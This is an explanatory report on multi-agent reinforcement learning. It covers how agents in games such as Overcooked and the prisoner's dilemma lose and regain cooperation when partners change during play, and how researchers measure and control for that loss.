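# Loss of cooperation in deep reinforcement learning when partners change during play

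## Policies, partners and the ways a partner can change

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The trained program, or agent, can learn to cooperate when it shares a game with others. For example, two agents in a simulated kitchen can learn to divide the chores, and two agents picking apples in the same orchard can learn to leave each other alone. Such cooperation often holds only with the partners an agent met in training. When a partner changes strategy during a game, is replaced by a stranger, or keeps learning, an agent that had cooperated well may keep acting as it did before, and the score falls, while other agents recover. Explaining this difference requires a fairly precise definition of a partner and of what it means for one to change.

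### Agents, games and training

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard picture. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which changes the state, and the environment returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

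With several agents, the model becomes a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of players, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted. Many games also have partial observability, where each player sees only its own part of the state.

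In this report, the ego agent is the agent whose behaviour an experiment tests, and a partner is any other agent in the game, whether its interests match the ego agent's or partly conflict with them. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms "learner" and "teammates" instead, while Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call all other agents "opponents", including cooperative ones.

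Because the transitions and rewards depend on everyone's actions, the ego agent's expected return, V(π, σ), depends on both its own policy π and its partner's policy σ. The best response to σ is the π that maximizes V(π, σ), so it may change when σ changes. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods suffice as long as σ stays fixed, since the partner is then another regular feature of the environment. Much of the field relies on this condition.

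An episode is one play of the game, from reset to reset. Training runs over many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each batch of experience. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained each agent for a billion steps. Testing comes after training, with the weights frozen. A frozen agent still reacts to what it observes, but only in ways it learned during training.

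In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with other agents that learn alongside it. Population-based training is a related method that keeps a pool of learning agents, draws pairs from it, and occasionally replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. In both methods, the agent meets only partners produced by the same training process. Each update changes the partner's weights slightly, so the partner changes a great deal over the whole of training but hardly at all within any one episode.

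An agent's ability to respond to its partner during a test depends heavily on memory. A plain feedforward network computes its action from the current observation alone. A recurrent policy also uses a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the old list and the new observation. The agents in Melting Pot 2.0 use a common recurrent design, the LSTM, with 128 units. Once the weights are frozen, the hidden state is the only place inside such a network that can hold what it has learned about its current partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) probes the hidden state to see whether it encodes a partner's speed or competence, and uses a feedforward network for comparison.

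The software normally resets the hidden state at the start of each episode, so the agent meets that episode's partner with a blank memory. One exception is *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which gives its agent a record of observations and actions that spans several episodes and, during training, clears it only after the set number of episodes is complete.

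### A shared kitchen and a dilemma

In a fully cooperative game all players receive the same reward. The usual example is Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted from a video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, and at each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with the tile it faces. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, and both receive 20 points. Carroll and colleagues added up the reward over 400 steps.

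Their five layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. Forced Coordination places them where neither can serve a dish alone. Counter Circuit has a long route around the counter, and the good but non-obvious strategy is to pass onions across it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) was still using the same five layouts in November 2026.

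Misjudging a partner can hurt an agent even when the two share a reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but its partner fails to do its part and they get 1, the worst result available. An opponent's mistake helps the agent, but a teammate's mistake hurts it, especially if the agent had counted on the teammate to play correctly.

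The other family of games is the social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues use, with the ego agent's payoff first in each cell, the numbers are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ego agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

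Defecting gives the ego agent a higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) state the general conditions for such a dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S must all hold, along with at least one of T > R, which they call greed, and P > S, which they call fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5) means that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

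Leibo and colleagues argue that outside a payoff table, which treats cooperation as a single move, cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and belongs to policies rather than to elementary actions. In their grid-world game Gathering, players collect apples for one point each and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. Because no single shot amounts to defection, they measured how often a policy fires and set thresholds. Policies that fire rarely count as cooperative, those that fire often count as defecting, and some fall in between. In Cleanup, another standard game of this kind, apples grow only while the river is clean enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses both games, with episodes of 1,000 steps.

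Agapiou and colleagues turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game played on a grid. Players start with one "cooperate" and one "defect" resource and move around collecting more. An encounter begins when one player hits the other with an interaction beam. The shares of the two resources in a player's inventory then act as the probabilities of a mixed strategy, and each player receives the expected payoff from the table. If the ego agent holds five cooperate resources and one defect resource, and its partner holds the reverse, their probabilities of cooperating are 5/6 and 1/6, and they receive about 0.69 and 4.03 points respectively. Both inventories then reset to one of each resource, and the players return after five steps out of play. In the two-player version, an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, which gives trained agents time for more than 50 encounters.

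A player can see its own inventory but not its partner's. The ego agent can therefore discover that a partner has switched to defection only by watching which resources the partner picks up, or from the payoff of the next encounter or two.

### Five kinds of change

A switch is an abrupt change from one policy to another by the same partner. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify this as drastic adaptation and set no limit on how much the new strategy can differ from the old one. Experimenters can also force a switch. In an Overcooked test for *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), they replaced the partner's policy mid-episode with one that had a different strategy.

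In a replacement, a partner leaves during the episode and another agent takes its place. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) studies the more general case of open teams, where agents with various fixed policies come and go at any time without notice. (Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, without prior agreement or joint training.) The role the ego agent should fill changes with the team's membership and sometimes its size.

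Drift is gradual, and it usually happens because the partner is still learning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues define it as change in which some measure of distance between the partner's policies at successive steps always stays below a small bound ε. The bound applies to each step, not to the total, so a partner that drifts for long enough can end up with any policy.

An isolated error is a single action that differs from what the partner's policy would ordinarily choose, after which the partner follows its policy as before. Game theorists call this a trembling hand. One test partner in *Melting Pot 2.0* plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last action, except that it occasionally defects when it should cooperate.

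Finally, a partner can change its behaviour while its policy stays fixed, because the policy already covers the new situation. Agapiou and colleagues include partners called grim reciprocators, which cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode. In a combat game in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponent is "fixed but state-reactive", meaning that it moves and attacks differently when the ego agent's team takes up different positions.

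These distinctions matter because no single response suits every case. The ego agent should discard most of what it had inferred about the partner after a switch, but none of it after an error. If the partner drifts, the agent should revise its inferences steadily. If a grim reciprocator has started to defect, the agent should check whether its own recent actions or another player's triggered the defection. A single unexpected defection is consistent with nearly all of these explanations, and the agent can tell them apart only from the partner's later behaviour.

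### Where the definitions get difficult

Take a tit-for-tat player that has cooperated for ten rounds. The ego agent defects in round 11, and in round 12 the partner defects too. Its behaviour has changed and its policy has not. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify tit-for-tat as a stationary strategy for this reason: its description mentions past actions and never the time. They say the same of Pavlov, which cooperates after a round in which both players did the same thing and defects otherwise. An ego agent that has learned either rule can predict the defection before it comes. (What tit-for-tat does after an accidental defection is a separate problem.)

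A partner in *Melting Pot 2.0* that cooperates for a while and then defects is harder to classify. One can describe it as two policies with a switch between them, or as one policy that cooperates up to a certain point and then defects. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, since any sequence of policies can be written as a single longer one. Looking inside the bot does not settle the question either. Agapiou and colleagues built some of their test partners by training several simple behaviours separately and joining them with a script of the form "if this event, run that behaviour", so one fixed program contains what look like several policies.

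It seems more useful to ask what causes the change. One scripted partner in the game Clean Up cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. The ego agent can cause, prevent and reverse that change, so it makes sense to treat the whole pattern as one policy and learn it. If a clock or an experimenter causes the change, the ego agent can't influence it, and for the agent's purposes the partner has switched policies.

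It is also hard to say whether a learning partner is changing its policy or following a fixed one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a partner by a function that takes the history of observations and returns a policy, but note that the function could instead map histories directly to actions. Under the second description, a partner that is still learning follows a fixed, though very long, rule. By convention, a partner is drifting if its weights are being updated, and following one policy if its weights are frozen, even if its hidden state changes. This distinction is not sharp either. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models against a varied set of co-players and found that the resulting agents adapt to a co-player during the episode, in effect running a learning algorithm inside the game. To the other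 player, such a partner would look much like one that drifts.

The line between an error and a policy is also blurry. Strictly speaking, a tit-for-tat player that defects at random one time in ten follows a fixed, partly random policy and never makes an error. The term "error" is still useful because the ego agent can learn very little from a random defection about what the partner will do next, but may learn a great deal from a deliberate one.

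In the limiting case of replacement, the newcomer follows the same policy as the agent it replaced. The ego agent's best response is then unchanged, and experimenting because its partner is new only does harm. However, the same policy may act differently with an empty memory. A grim reciprocator that has suffered a defection will never cooperate again in that episode, but a fresh copy with identical weights can cooperate.

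Finally, two observers of the same partner can disagree about whether it changed, even if both reason well. Observations are local to each agent, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues stress, and an agent can only estimate what its partner has seen. In one eight-player scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0*, three agents under test share the grid with five grim reciprocators. Some of these retaliate permanently after a single defection, others only after a second or a third. If one agent under test triggers a reciprocator's retaliation by defecting out of sight of the other two, it can recognize the hostility that follows as the predictable result of a fixed policy, but to a companion that has cooperated throughout, the reciprocator seems to have turned hostile for no reason.

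### Changes within an episode and between episodes

Papers use the word "non-stationary" for partners that change at very different times, and what a test can show depends on that timing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) separate three cases in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*: teammates whose policies change during training, teammates who differ from one episode to the next, and teammates who change suddenly within an episode. They found that earlier work had concentrated on the first two.

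If an agent's memory is reset at the start of each episode and it meets a new partner then, it only has to identify that partner. Its hidden state holds no information about earlier partners, and every observation concerns the current one. If the change comes during the episode, say at step 200, the hidden state already contains evidence about a different partner or about the same partner's old policy. The agent then has to detect that this evidence is out of date before it can identify the new partner or policy. An agent that is good at identifying new partners may still fail here, because its training never required it to abandon a conclusion.

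Some recent tests can be mistaken for tests of change within an episode. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, sets the opponent's strategy once per episode. After training on several opponent strategies, two widely used methods won about 60 per cent of games against strategies they had seen and roughly 20 per cent against new ones. The methods therefore generalised poorly to unfamiliar opponents, but the test did not measure how they would perform if a familiar opponent changed strategy partway through an episode.

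Ma and colleagues also ask whether their agent can adapt to partners with "sudden changes". Their agent is an in-between case, because its record can last longer than an episode. The network that summarises the record averages over episodes, giving each the same weight. If the partners change after five episodes, the new partners supply only a sixth of the average one episode later, unless something clears the record first. A change between episodes can therefore still leave the agent relying on old evidence if it comes between two resets of the memory. For most agents, those resets happen at the start of each episode.

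In most scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the partners are new to the agent but keep to one way of playing. In a few, they change during play. In one set of these, an agent joins seven others in a game where players score only by collecting the same colour of resource as whoever they meet. All seven begin with one colour and later switch to another. In a different game, the seven switch between two options every two encounters, a pattern the agent could in principle learn. Yuan and colleagues describe a method called Macop, which its developers tested with teammates who switch both within and between rounds of play.

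## How the loss and recovery of cooperation are measured

When a partner changes during a game, the ego agent's reward often drops and may then recover. Some of the drop can occur because the new partner is worse at the game. A fair measurement therefore compares the ego agent's reward with what an agent already familiar with the new partner would earn from the same point in the game.

### Five quantities and an example

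The immediate drop is the reward rate just before the change minus the rate just after it. Recovery time is how long the agent takes to reach a stated share of the reference level, for example 90 per cent. The reward lost until recovery is the total shortfall below the reference level during that time, and the final level is the rate at which the agent settles. Regret is the total shortfall over a fixed period, whether or not the agent recovers:

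regret = Σ (bₜ − rₜ), summed over the T steps after the change

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and bₜ is the reward the familiar agent would earn at that step. If an agent settles well below the reference level, its recovery time is undefined, but its regret keeps growing with T.

Suppose an agent in the soup kitchen makes 10 soups per 100 steps with its first partner. The partner then switches policy, and the agent makes 2, 5 and 8 soups over the next three windows of 100 steps. An agent familiar with the new policy makes 8 per window.

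| Steps after the switch | Agent | Familiar agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 101–200 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 201–300 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 24 | 9 |

In a plain before-and-after comparison, output falls by half, from the 30 soups expected at the old rate to 15. But 6 of the 15 lost soups are due to the weaker partner, because even the familiar agent makes only 24. Slow adaptation accounts for the other 9, which is 37.5 per cent of 24. The immediate drop from 10 soups to 2 splits in the same way, with 2 of the 8 lost soups due to the partner and 6 to the agent.

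Recovery time depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent of the reference level (7.2 soups), the agent recovers in the third window, and with 60 per cent (4.8 soups), it recovers in the second. An experimenter who waited for a return to the old rate of 10 soups would conclude that the agent never recovered, although by the third window it was doing as well as the familiar agent.

The before-and-after comparison can also miss a real loss. If the new partner is stronger, the agent might keep making 10 soups per window when an agent familiar with that partner would make 14. The graph would show no dip, even though the agent makes 4 fewer soups per window than it could.

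Recovery times also need a rule for noise, since cooperation can rise by chance in a single window, and a rule for runs that never recover. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of rule to measure loss instead of recovery. They studied whether further training destroys cooperation that agents have already learned, with no change of partner. They tested frozen copies of the agents at fixed intervals and counted cooperation as lost only at the fifth failed test in a row. They treated runs that stayed cooperative to the end as right-censored, meaning that the loss had not happened by the time observation stopped but might have happened later.

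The same treatment suits recovery time. Suppose three runs out of ten recover 100 steps after the switch, and the other seven have not recovered when observation stops at 300 steps. Averaging only the three that recovered gives a recovery time of 100 steps, which is badly misleading. Counting the other seven as 300 steps each gives an average of 240, which is still a lower bound.

### Controls that separate the causes

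Subtracting the familiar agent's score removes the effect of a weaker partner. The remaining difference of 9 soups could have several causes, each of which needs a different control.

The familiar agent is one of these controls. Experimenters usually obtain it by training a best response, an agent that learns only with the new partner. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, uses a ratio called Best Response Proximity, which divides the ego agent's return by that of an approximate best response to the same partner. In the soup example it is 15/24, or about 0.63. *ZSC-Eval* argues against averaging raw returns because partners differ in how well they can cooperate, so a low return with a poor partner may be a good result. It also recommends reporting 95 per cent confidence intervals and the range of the middle half of the scores. The best response is itself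 a trained network, so if its training fell short, the reference level is too low and the ego agent looks better than it is.

The state of the game at the switch can also complicate the measurement. The old partner may have left the pots half full and the ego agent stuck in a corridor, a situation that neither the ego agent nor the new partner met in training. Researchers can account for this by saving the complete game state at the switch and starting every comparison run from it, including the best response's. If the best response also starts slowly, the leftover state explains part of the dip.

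Changing the partner and the state together in an Overcooked experiment makes it easy to confuse their effects. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) added to the training data states that an agent might encounter with unknown partners. It concluded that failures with new partners in the original game came largely from poor coverage of such states rather than from a harder coordination problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) separates the two effects with unit tests, which are short Overcooked situations where the right behaviour is unambiguous. Some tests present an unusual state and others an unusual partner. In one test, the partner has stopped playing, so the agent should deliver the soup itself. This test also requires memory, because the agent can tell that the partner is inactive only by remembering the previous steps. No agent scored above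 65 per cent on the tests as a whole.

Two more controls are based on experimental logic, not on a published result. The first replaces the partner with an identical copy that has the same weights, position and hidden state. Since this changes nothing in the game, the average score should stay the same. If it falls, the swapping procedure is at fault and might, for instance, be making the partner drop the onion it was carrying. The second control repeats the swap with a copy whose hidden state is empty, which shows how much the score falls when the partner loses its own memory.

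The other is to clear the ego agent's memory at the moment of the switch. Suppose the agent in the soup example then makes 6, 7 and 8 soups, 21 in all. This recovers 6 of the 9 lost soups, which suggests that outdated evidence about the old partner was the main cause of the loss. The other 3 are lost while the agent gets to know the new partner from nothing. If the agent still makes 2, 5 and 8 soups, outdated memory was probably not the problem, and the agent may never have learned a quick way to identify this partner.

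Clearing the memory also erases what the agent remembered about the kitchen, and the network may never have had a blank memory halfway through a game. Experimenters should therefore clear the memory in some runs where the partner stays the same, and account for any drop in performance they find there.

Some agents keep an explicit estimate of what their partner is like, which can be checked separately from the reward. If the estimate is right but the reward stays low, the problem is in how the agent acts on the estimate. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies a robot that shares a workspace with another agent whose behaviour can switch once. It counts a detection when the robot's estimated probability of a switch crosses a threshold within a tolerance window around the true time. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic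 Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures the distance between a partner's estimated and true capabilities, where 0 means a perfect match. After the partner's capabilities changed following five tasks, this distance fell to about 0.1.

A plain recurrent policy has no explicit estimate of its partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* instead compares the agent's hidden states after a switch with those from episodes in which it had the second partner from the start. Similar hidden states suggest that the agent's memory has adjusted to the new partner, although they don't prove that the agent uses that information.

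### The measures in use

An early measure of recovery was a team's average time to agreement, which does not use reward. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) measures the time from when any member selects a new team plan until all members are again following the same plan, then averages these intervals. This works well for agents that have explicit plans, but neural network policies do not have them, so researchers mostly infer recovery from the score.

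Throughput over a sliding window is the finest-grained of the current measures. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, throughput at step t is the slope of a straight line fitted to the cumulative reward from step t − 25 to step t + 25. The experimenters switched the partner at step 300 without resetting the game or the agent's memory, so the curve can show a drop and a recovery within one episode. However, the window blurs the timing, so a sudden fall at step 300 begins to show at about step 275 and is not fully visible until about step 325. A pot that the agent filled while playing with the old partner may also yield reward after the switch.

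Soups are also rare. One group of agents in the study averaged about nine per 400-step episode, or little more than one per window, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many episodes. This can hide differences between episodes. If half recover immediately and half never do, the average looks like a partial recovery, even though no single episode partially recovered.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, measured recovery in episodes. Their agent is a sequence model that reads its five most recent episodes before choosing actions. They let it play a few episodes with one partner, switched to another, and counted the episodes until the agent reached the return it gets with the new partner when there has been no switch. Across three pairs of partners, each tested in both directions, recovery took one to six episodes, with a mean of 3.67.

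The no-switch return is a better target than the score with the old partner because it allows for the new partner being weaker. But it reflects the agent's own performance, which may be low. In the same kitchen layout, the agent averaged 47 per cent of the best response's return across ten test partners. An agent can therefore recover fully by this criterion and still earn less than half of what is attainable. The switch also happened between episodes, so the count does not show how fast the agent would adjust within one.

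Zhang and colleagues take the difference in performance between episodes with stable teammates and episodes in which teammates change, and scale it by the best return. As long as both conditions draw on the same pool of teammates, the effects of strong and weak newcomers should roughly average out. The result measures the average performance lost when teammates change, but not how long recovery takes. In their foraging game, teammates changed every five to eight steps, which leaves hardly any time to recover fully.

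A poorly performing agent can also show a small difference. In that game, a method called ODITS fell from a return of 0.637 with stable teammates to 0.352 with changing ones, a loss of 0.285. PEARL, a method carried over from single-agent learning, fell from 0.507 to 0.288, a loss of 0.219. PEARL appears more stable, but its return was lower in both conditions. It still appears slightly more stable when each loss is divided by the method's return with stable teammates, with a loss of 43 per cent against 45 for ODITS. Both returns therefore have to be reported alongside the difference.

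In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) paired sequence models with an unfamiliar partner for 100 episodes. They measured adaptation gain, which is the mean return of the last 20 episodes minus that of the first 20. The partner stayed fixed, so the gain measures adaptation to an unfamiliar partner rather than recovery from a change, but an experimenter could also calculate it after a partner switch.

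Adaptation gain underrates fast learners. An agent that earns nothing for three episodes and 40 in every episode after that averages 34 over its first 20 episodes and 40 over its last 20, so its gain is 6. An agent that improves steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 episodes has a gain of about 8, even though it earns far less in nearly every episode. An agent that adapts completely within its first few steps has a gain close to zero.

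### What a flat curve can mean

Jing and colleagues found small gains and mostly flat curves. A flat curve can mean that the agent adapted too fast for the measure to register, that the partner needed no help, or that the agent never responded to its partner.

When Jing and colleagues tested their two main models with the most self-sufficient family of partners, both earned 40.0 in one layout. An agent choosing actions at random earned 38.8, so the partner was doing nearly all the work. With the least cooperative family, both models earned 0.0 in the same layout. Neither score is evidence of adaptation. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models appear to run one average policy whoever the partner is, and note that the self-sufficient partners heavily skew the models' overall averages.

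An agent that does not respond to its partner can look robust to a partner change. If it repeats a fixed routine that happens to suit both partners equally well, its reward does not dip. The experiment therefore needs partners who call for different responses, and a measure of whether the agent's behaviour differs between them. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* provides such a measure. Its ego agent can tell the partner which of two subtasks to work on, so the experimenters correlated the partner's relative speed at a subtask with the time the partner spent on it. If the agent ignored its partner's abilities, this correlation should be near zero, however good the agent's score.

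A rising curve is stronger evidence, but with human partners the curve may rise only because the people are learning the game. *NestRL* (2026) controls for this by having 25 participants each play with two agents. The rate of successful deliveries rose over five consecutive episodes with one agent and stayed flat with the other, and the difference between the slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Since the same people played with both agents, their own practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

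### Melting Pot's scale and where it fails

Raw returns are hard to compare between games, because an apple and a soup have no common unit. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou and colleagues start from the mean return of the agents under test, leaving out the other players, and rescale it:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The low end of the scale, 0, is usually the score of an agent that acts at random. The high end, 1, is usually the score of an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario with the same partners. Like the best response in the soup example, the exploiter's score estimates what an agent could earn if it knew those partners.

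Agapiou and colleagues report that this scale does not work in some scenarios of Clean Up, the cooking games and other games, because the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The best-performing agent then sets the top of the scale, which makes the scores of ordinary trained agents look artificially high. If the random agent and the exploiter each earn 10 and a trained agent earns 12, the trained agent scores 1, no matter how much a better method could have earned. In a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors, the standard exploiter did no better than the random agent in any of the five scenarios listed, but a replacement trained with another algorithm did well. An exploiter may therefore fail only because its training method got stuck.

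The random agent's score is also not always a lower limit. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because its partners were competent cooks and it stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. In an experiment on partner change, a collapse in the score may therefore come from active obstruction, and an agent that did nothing useful might have lost less.

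In the game Coins, rescaling instead inflates scores, because the random agent earns a large negative return while agents that all defect earn around zero. In a made-up example where the random agent earns −100 and the best agent earns 10, an agent earning zero scores 0.91. The trained agents scored high in Coins for this reason, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate. A rescaled score can be interpreted safely only alongside the raw returns at both ends of the scale.

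### Whose reward counts in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, unlike in a fully cooperative game, the choice of whose reward to record can reverse the result. For example, a partner in the prisoner's dilemma might switch from answering defection with defection to cooperating unconditionally. If the ego agent discovers this and begins to defect, then under the payoffs given earlier its reward per encounter rises from 3 to 5, while the partner's falls from 3 to 0 and the total falls from 6 to 5. An experimenter who recorded only the ego agent's reward would find that the change of partner did no harm, even though cooperation had ended.

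Regret makes this problem worse because, in these games, it measures how well an agent adapts for its own benefit rather than whether it cooperates. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, so an ego agent that keeps cooperating accumulates 2 points of regret per encounter. If the partner switches to unconditional defection, the ego agent "recovers" by defecting too. This raises its payoff from 0 to 1 and stops its regret from growing, even though neither agent now cooperates.

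Agapiou and colleagues keep the tested agents' own return as their main measure, partly because the total return of all players is always zero in some of their games. They also propose two secondary measures that would each show when an agent does well at its partners' expense: the average return of the other players and the inequality among them.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, make the group's welfare the main measure. They run a group with and without a disruption, such as the arrival of agents that overharvest a shared orchard, and compare the two curves. The failure profile F is the area under the disrupted curve divided by the area under the undisturbed one, from the disruption to the worst point. The recovery profile G is the same ratio from the worst point to the end of the recovery period.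 With tᵢ as the time of the disruption and Δt_f and Δt_r as the lengths of the two phases, the score is

J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

A score of 1 means that the disruption made no difference. The formula counts the time before the disruption as perfect performance, so the same loss scores higher when it comes later. If a group falls to half its normal consumption for 300 steps, it scores 0.75 when the disruption comes at step 300 but 0.875 when it comes at step 900. Scores are comparable only between disruptions that come at the same time. As Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues point out, the undisturbed curve is also not an ideal standard. A group that was already stripping the orchard could score close to 1 when a greedy newcomer arrives, because it had little cooperation to lose.

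Later work in this line uses several indicators at once. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) tracks each agent's consumption, the apples left in the environment, the inequality of consumption, and a hunger index based on how long agents wait between apples. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) combines its indicator scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, so plentiful apples cannot easily make up for an agent that goes hungry. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

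Cooperation can also be defined by behaviour as well as reward. In a two-player version of Cleanup, Hao and colleagues count a policy as cooperative only if it meets set standards for return, apples collected and pollution control, so a policy that earns a high return but lets the river fill with waste does not qualify.

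## The assumption that partners stay fixed

One explanation for lost cooperation is that the agent, or the method that trained it, relies on the partner staying the same. This assumption enters at several points in building and testing an agent, and correcting it at one point leaves it in place at the others.

### A partner folded into the environment

Suppose the rules of a game give the probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of reaching state s′ from state s when the ego agent does a and its partner does b. The ego agent does not control b. The partner's policy σ picks it with probability σ(b | s). Averaging over the partner's possible actions gives a transition rule in which b no longer appears:

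P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The expected reward is averaged in the same way. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem with a fixed rule for what follows each action, but only while σ stays fixed.

For example, suppose a pot in the soup kitchen holds two onions, and the ego agent waits beside it with a dish. The partner is carrying the third onion and adds it at the next step with probability 0.9, so the pot fills with that probability while the agent waits. If the partner switches to a policy that adds the onion with probability 0.1, the same action in the same state leads to a full pot with probability 0.1. What the agent learned about waiting is then wrong, even though the kitchen has not changed.

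*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, attributes this kind of instability to the structured learning of other agents, not to noise that is easy to approximate. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the change as ordinary randomness. An agent that averaged over equal periods with the two policies would estimate the chance of a full pot at 0.5, which is wrong for both.

The formula requires s to include everything the partner's choice depends on. For a tit-for-tat partner, s must include the ego agent's last move. A partner that forms beliefs about the ego agent is much harder to model this way, because its choices can depend on the whole history of play. For such partners, *NestRL* trains a network to compress the history into a short summary, so that the summary and the current observation are together approximately enough to choose an action.

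In its strong version, the assumption is that there is only one partner, with one policy. In its weak version, the partner can be any of many, and the agent isn't told which, but the partner keeps the same policy throughout. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the usual setting for recurrent policies in the weak form, with a hidden context that stays fixed for an extended interaction, sometimes over several episodes. An agent built this way can have high uncertainty about which partner it has while still treating a change in that partner as impossible.

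### Training data, learning target, memory and evaluation

In training, the agent usually starts each episode with a newly drawn partner and a reset memory and keeps that partner throughout, so it never experiences a switch. It also never visits the states that follow a switch, where even an agent with no memory can fail.

This gap in the data is not always harmful. In *One Policy, Many Bodies*, Cao, An and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to control simulated people and robots that carry furniture together, with the team fixed for each episode. In two demonstrations the team changed mid-carry and the policy handled the change. It observes its teammates at every step and keeps only four frames of their past motion, so it holds little outdated information after a change. It also receives a description of each teammate's body, which most agents would have to infer. Two demonstrations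 are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent trained only on unchanging teams can handle a change.

Many algorithms use a learning target that estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second term assumes that the partner will still be following σ from then on. Suppose a joint routine earns 1 point per step for as long as the partner keeps to it, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a partner who never changes, the routine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If there is a 2 per cent chance at each step that the partner abandons it for good, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34 points. An agent using the first figure would give up 50 points to set the routine up and would lose on average, even if it knew exactly what its partner was doing at the time.

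Changes in partners' policies during training also distort the learning target. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that algorithms that reuse stored experience are learning from policies the other agents no longer follow. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that the value function would become stationary again if it took the partners' policies as an input, but this would make the problem much larger. Because a partner's network has far too many weights to use as an input, the paper uses a "fingerprint" instead, a compact signal that varies smoothly over training. The fingerprint helps with a partner that drifts during training, but it does not prepare the agent for a switch of partners in the middle of a game.

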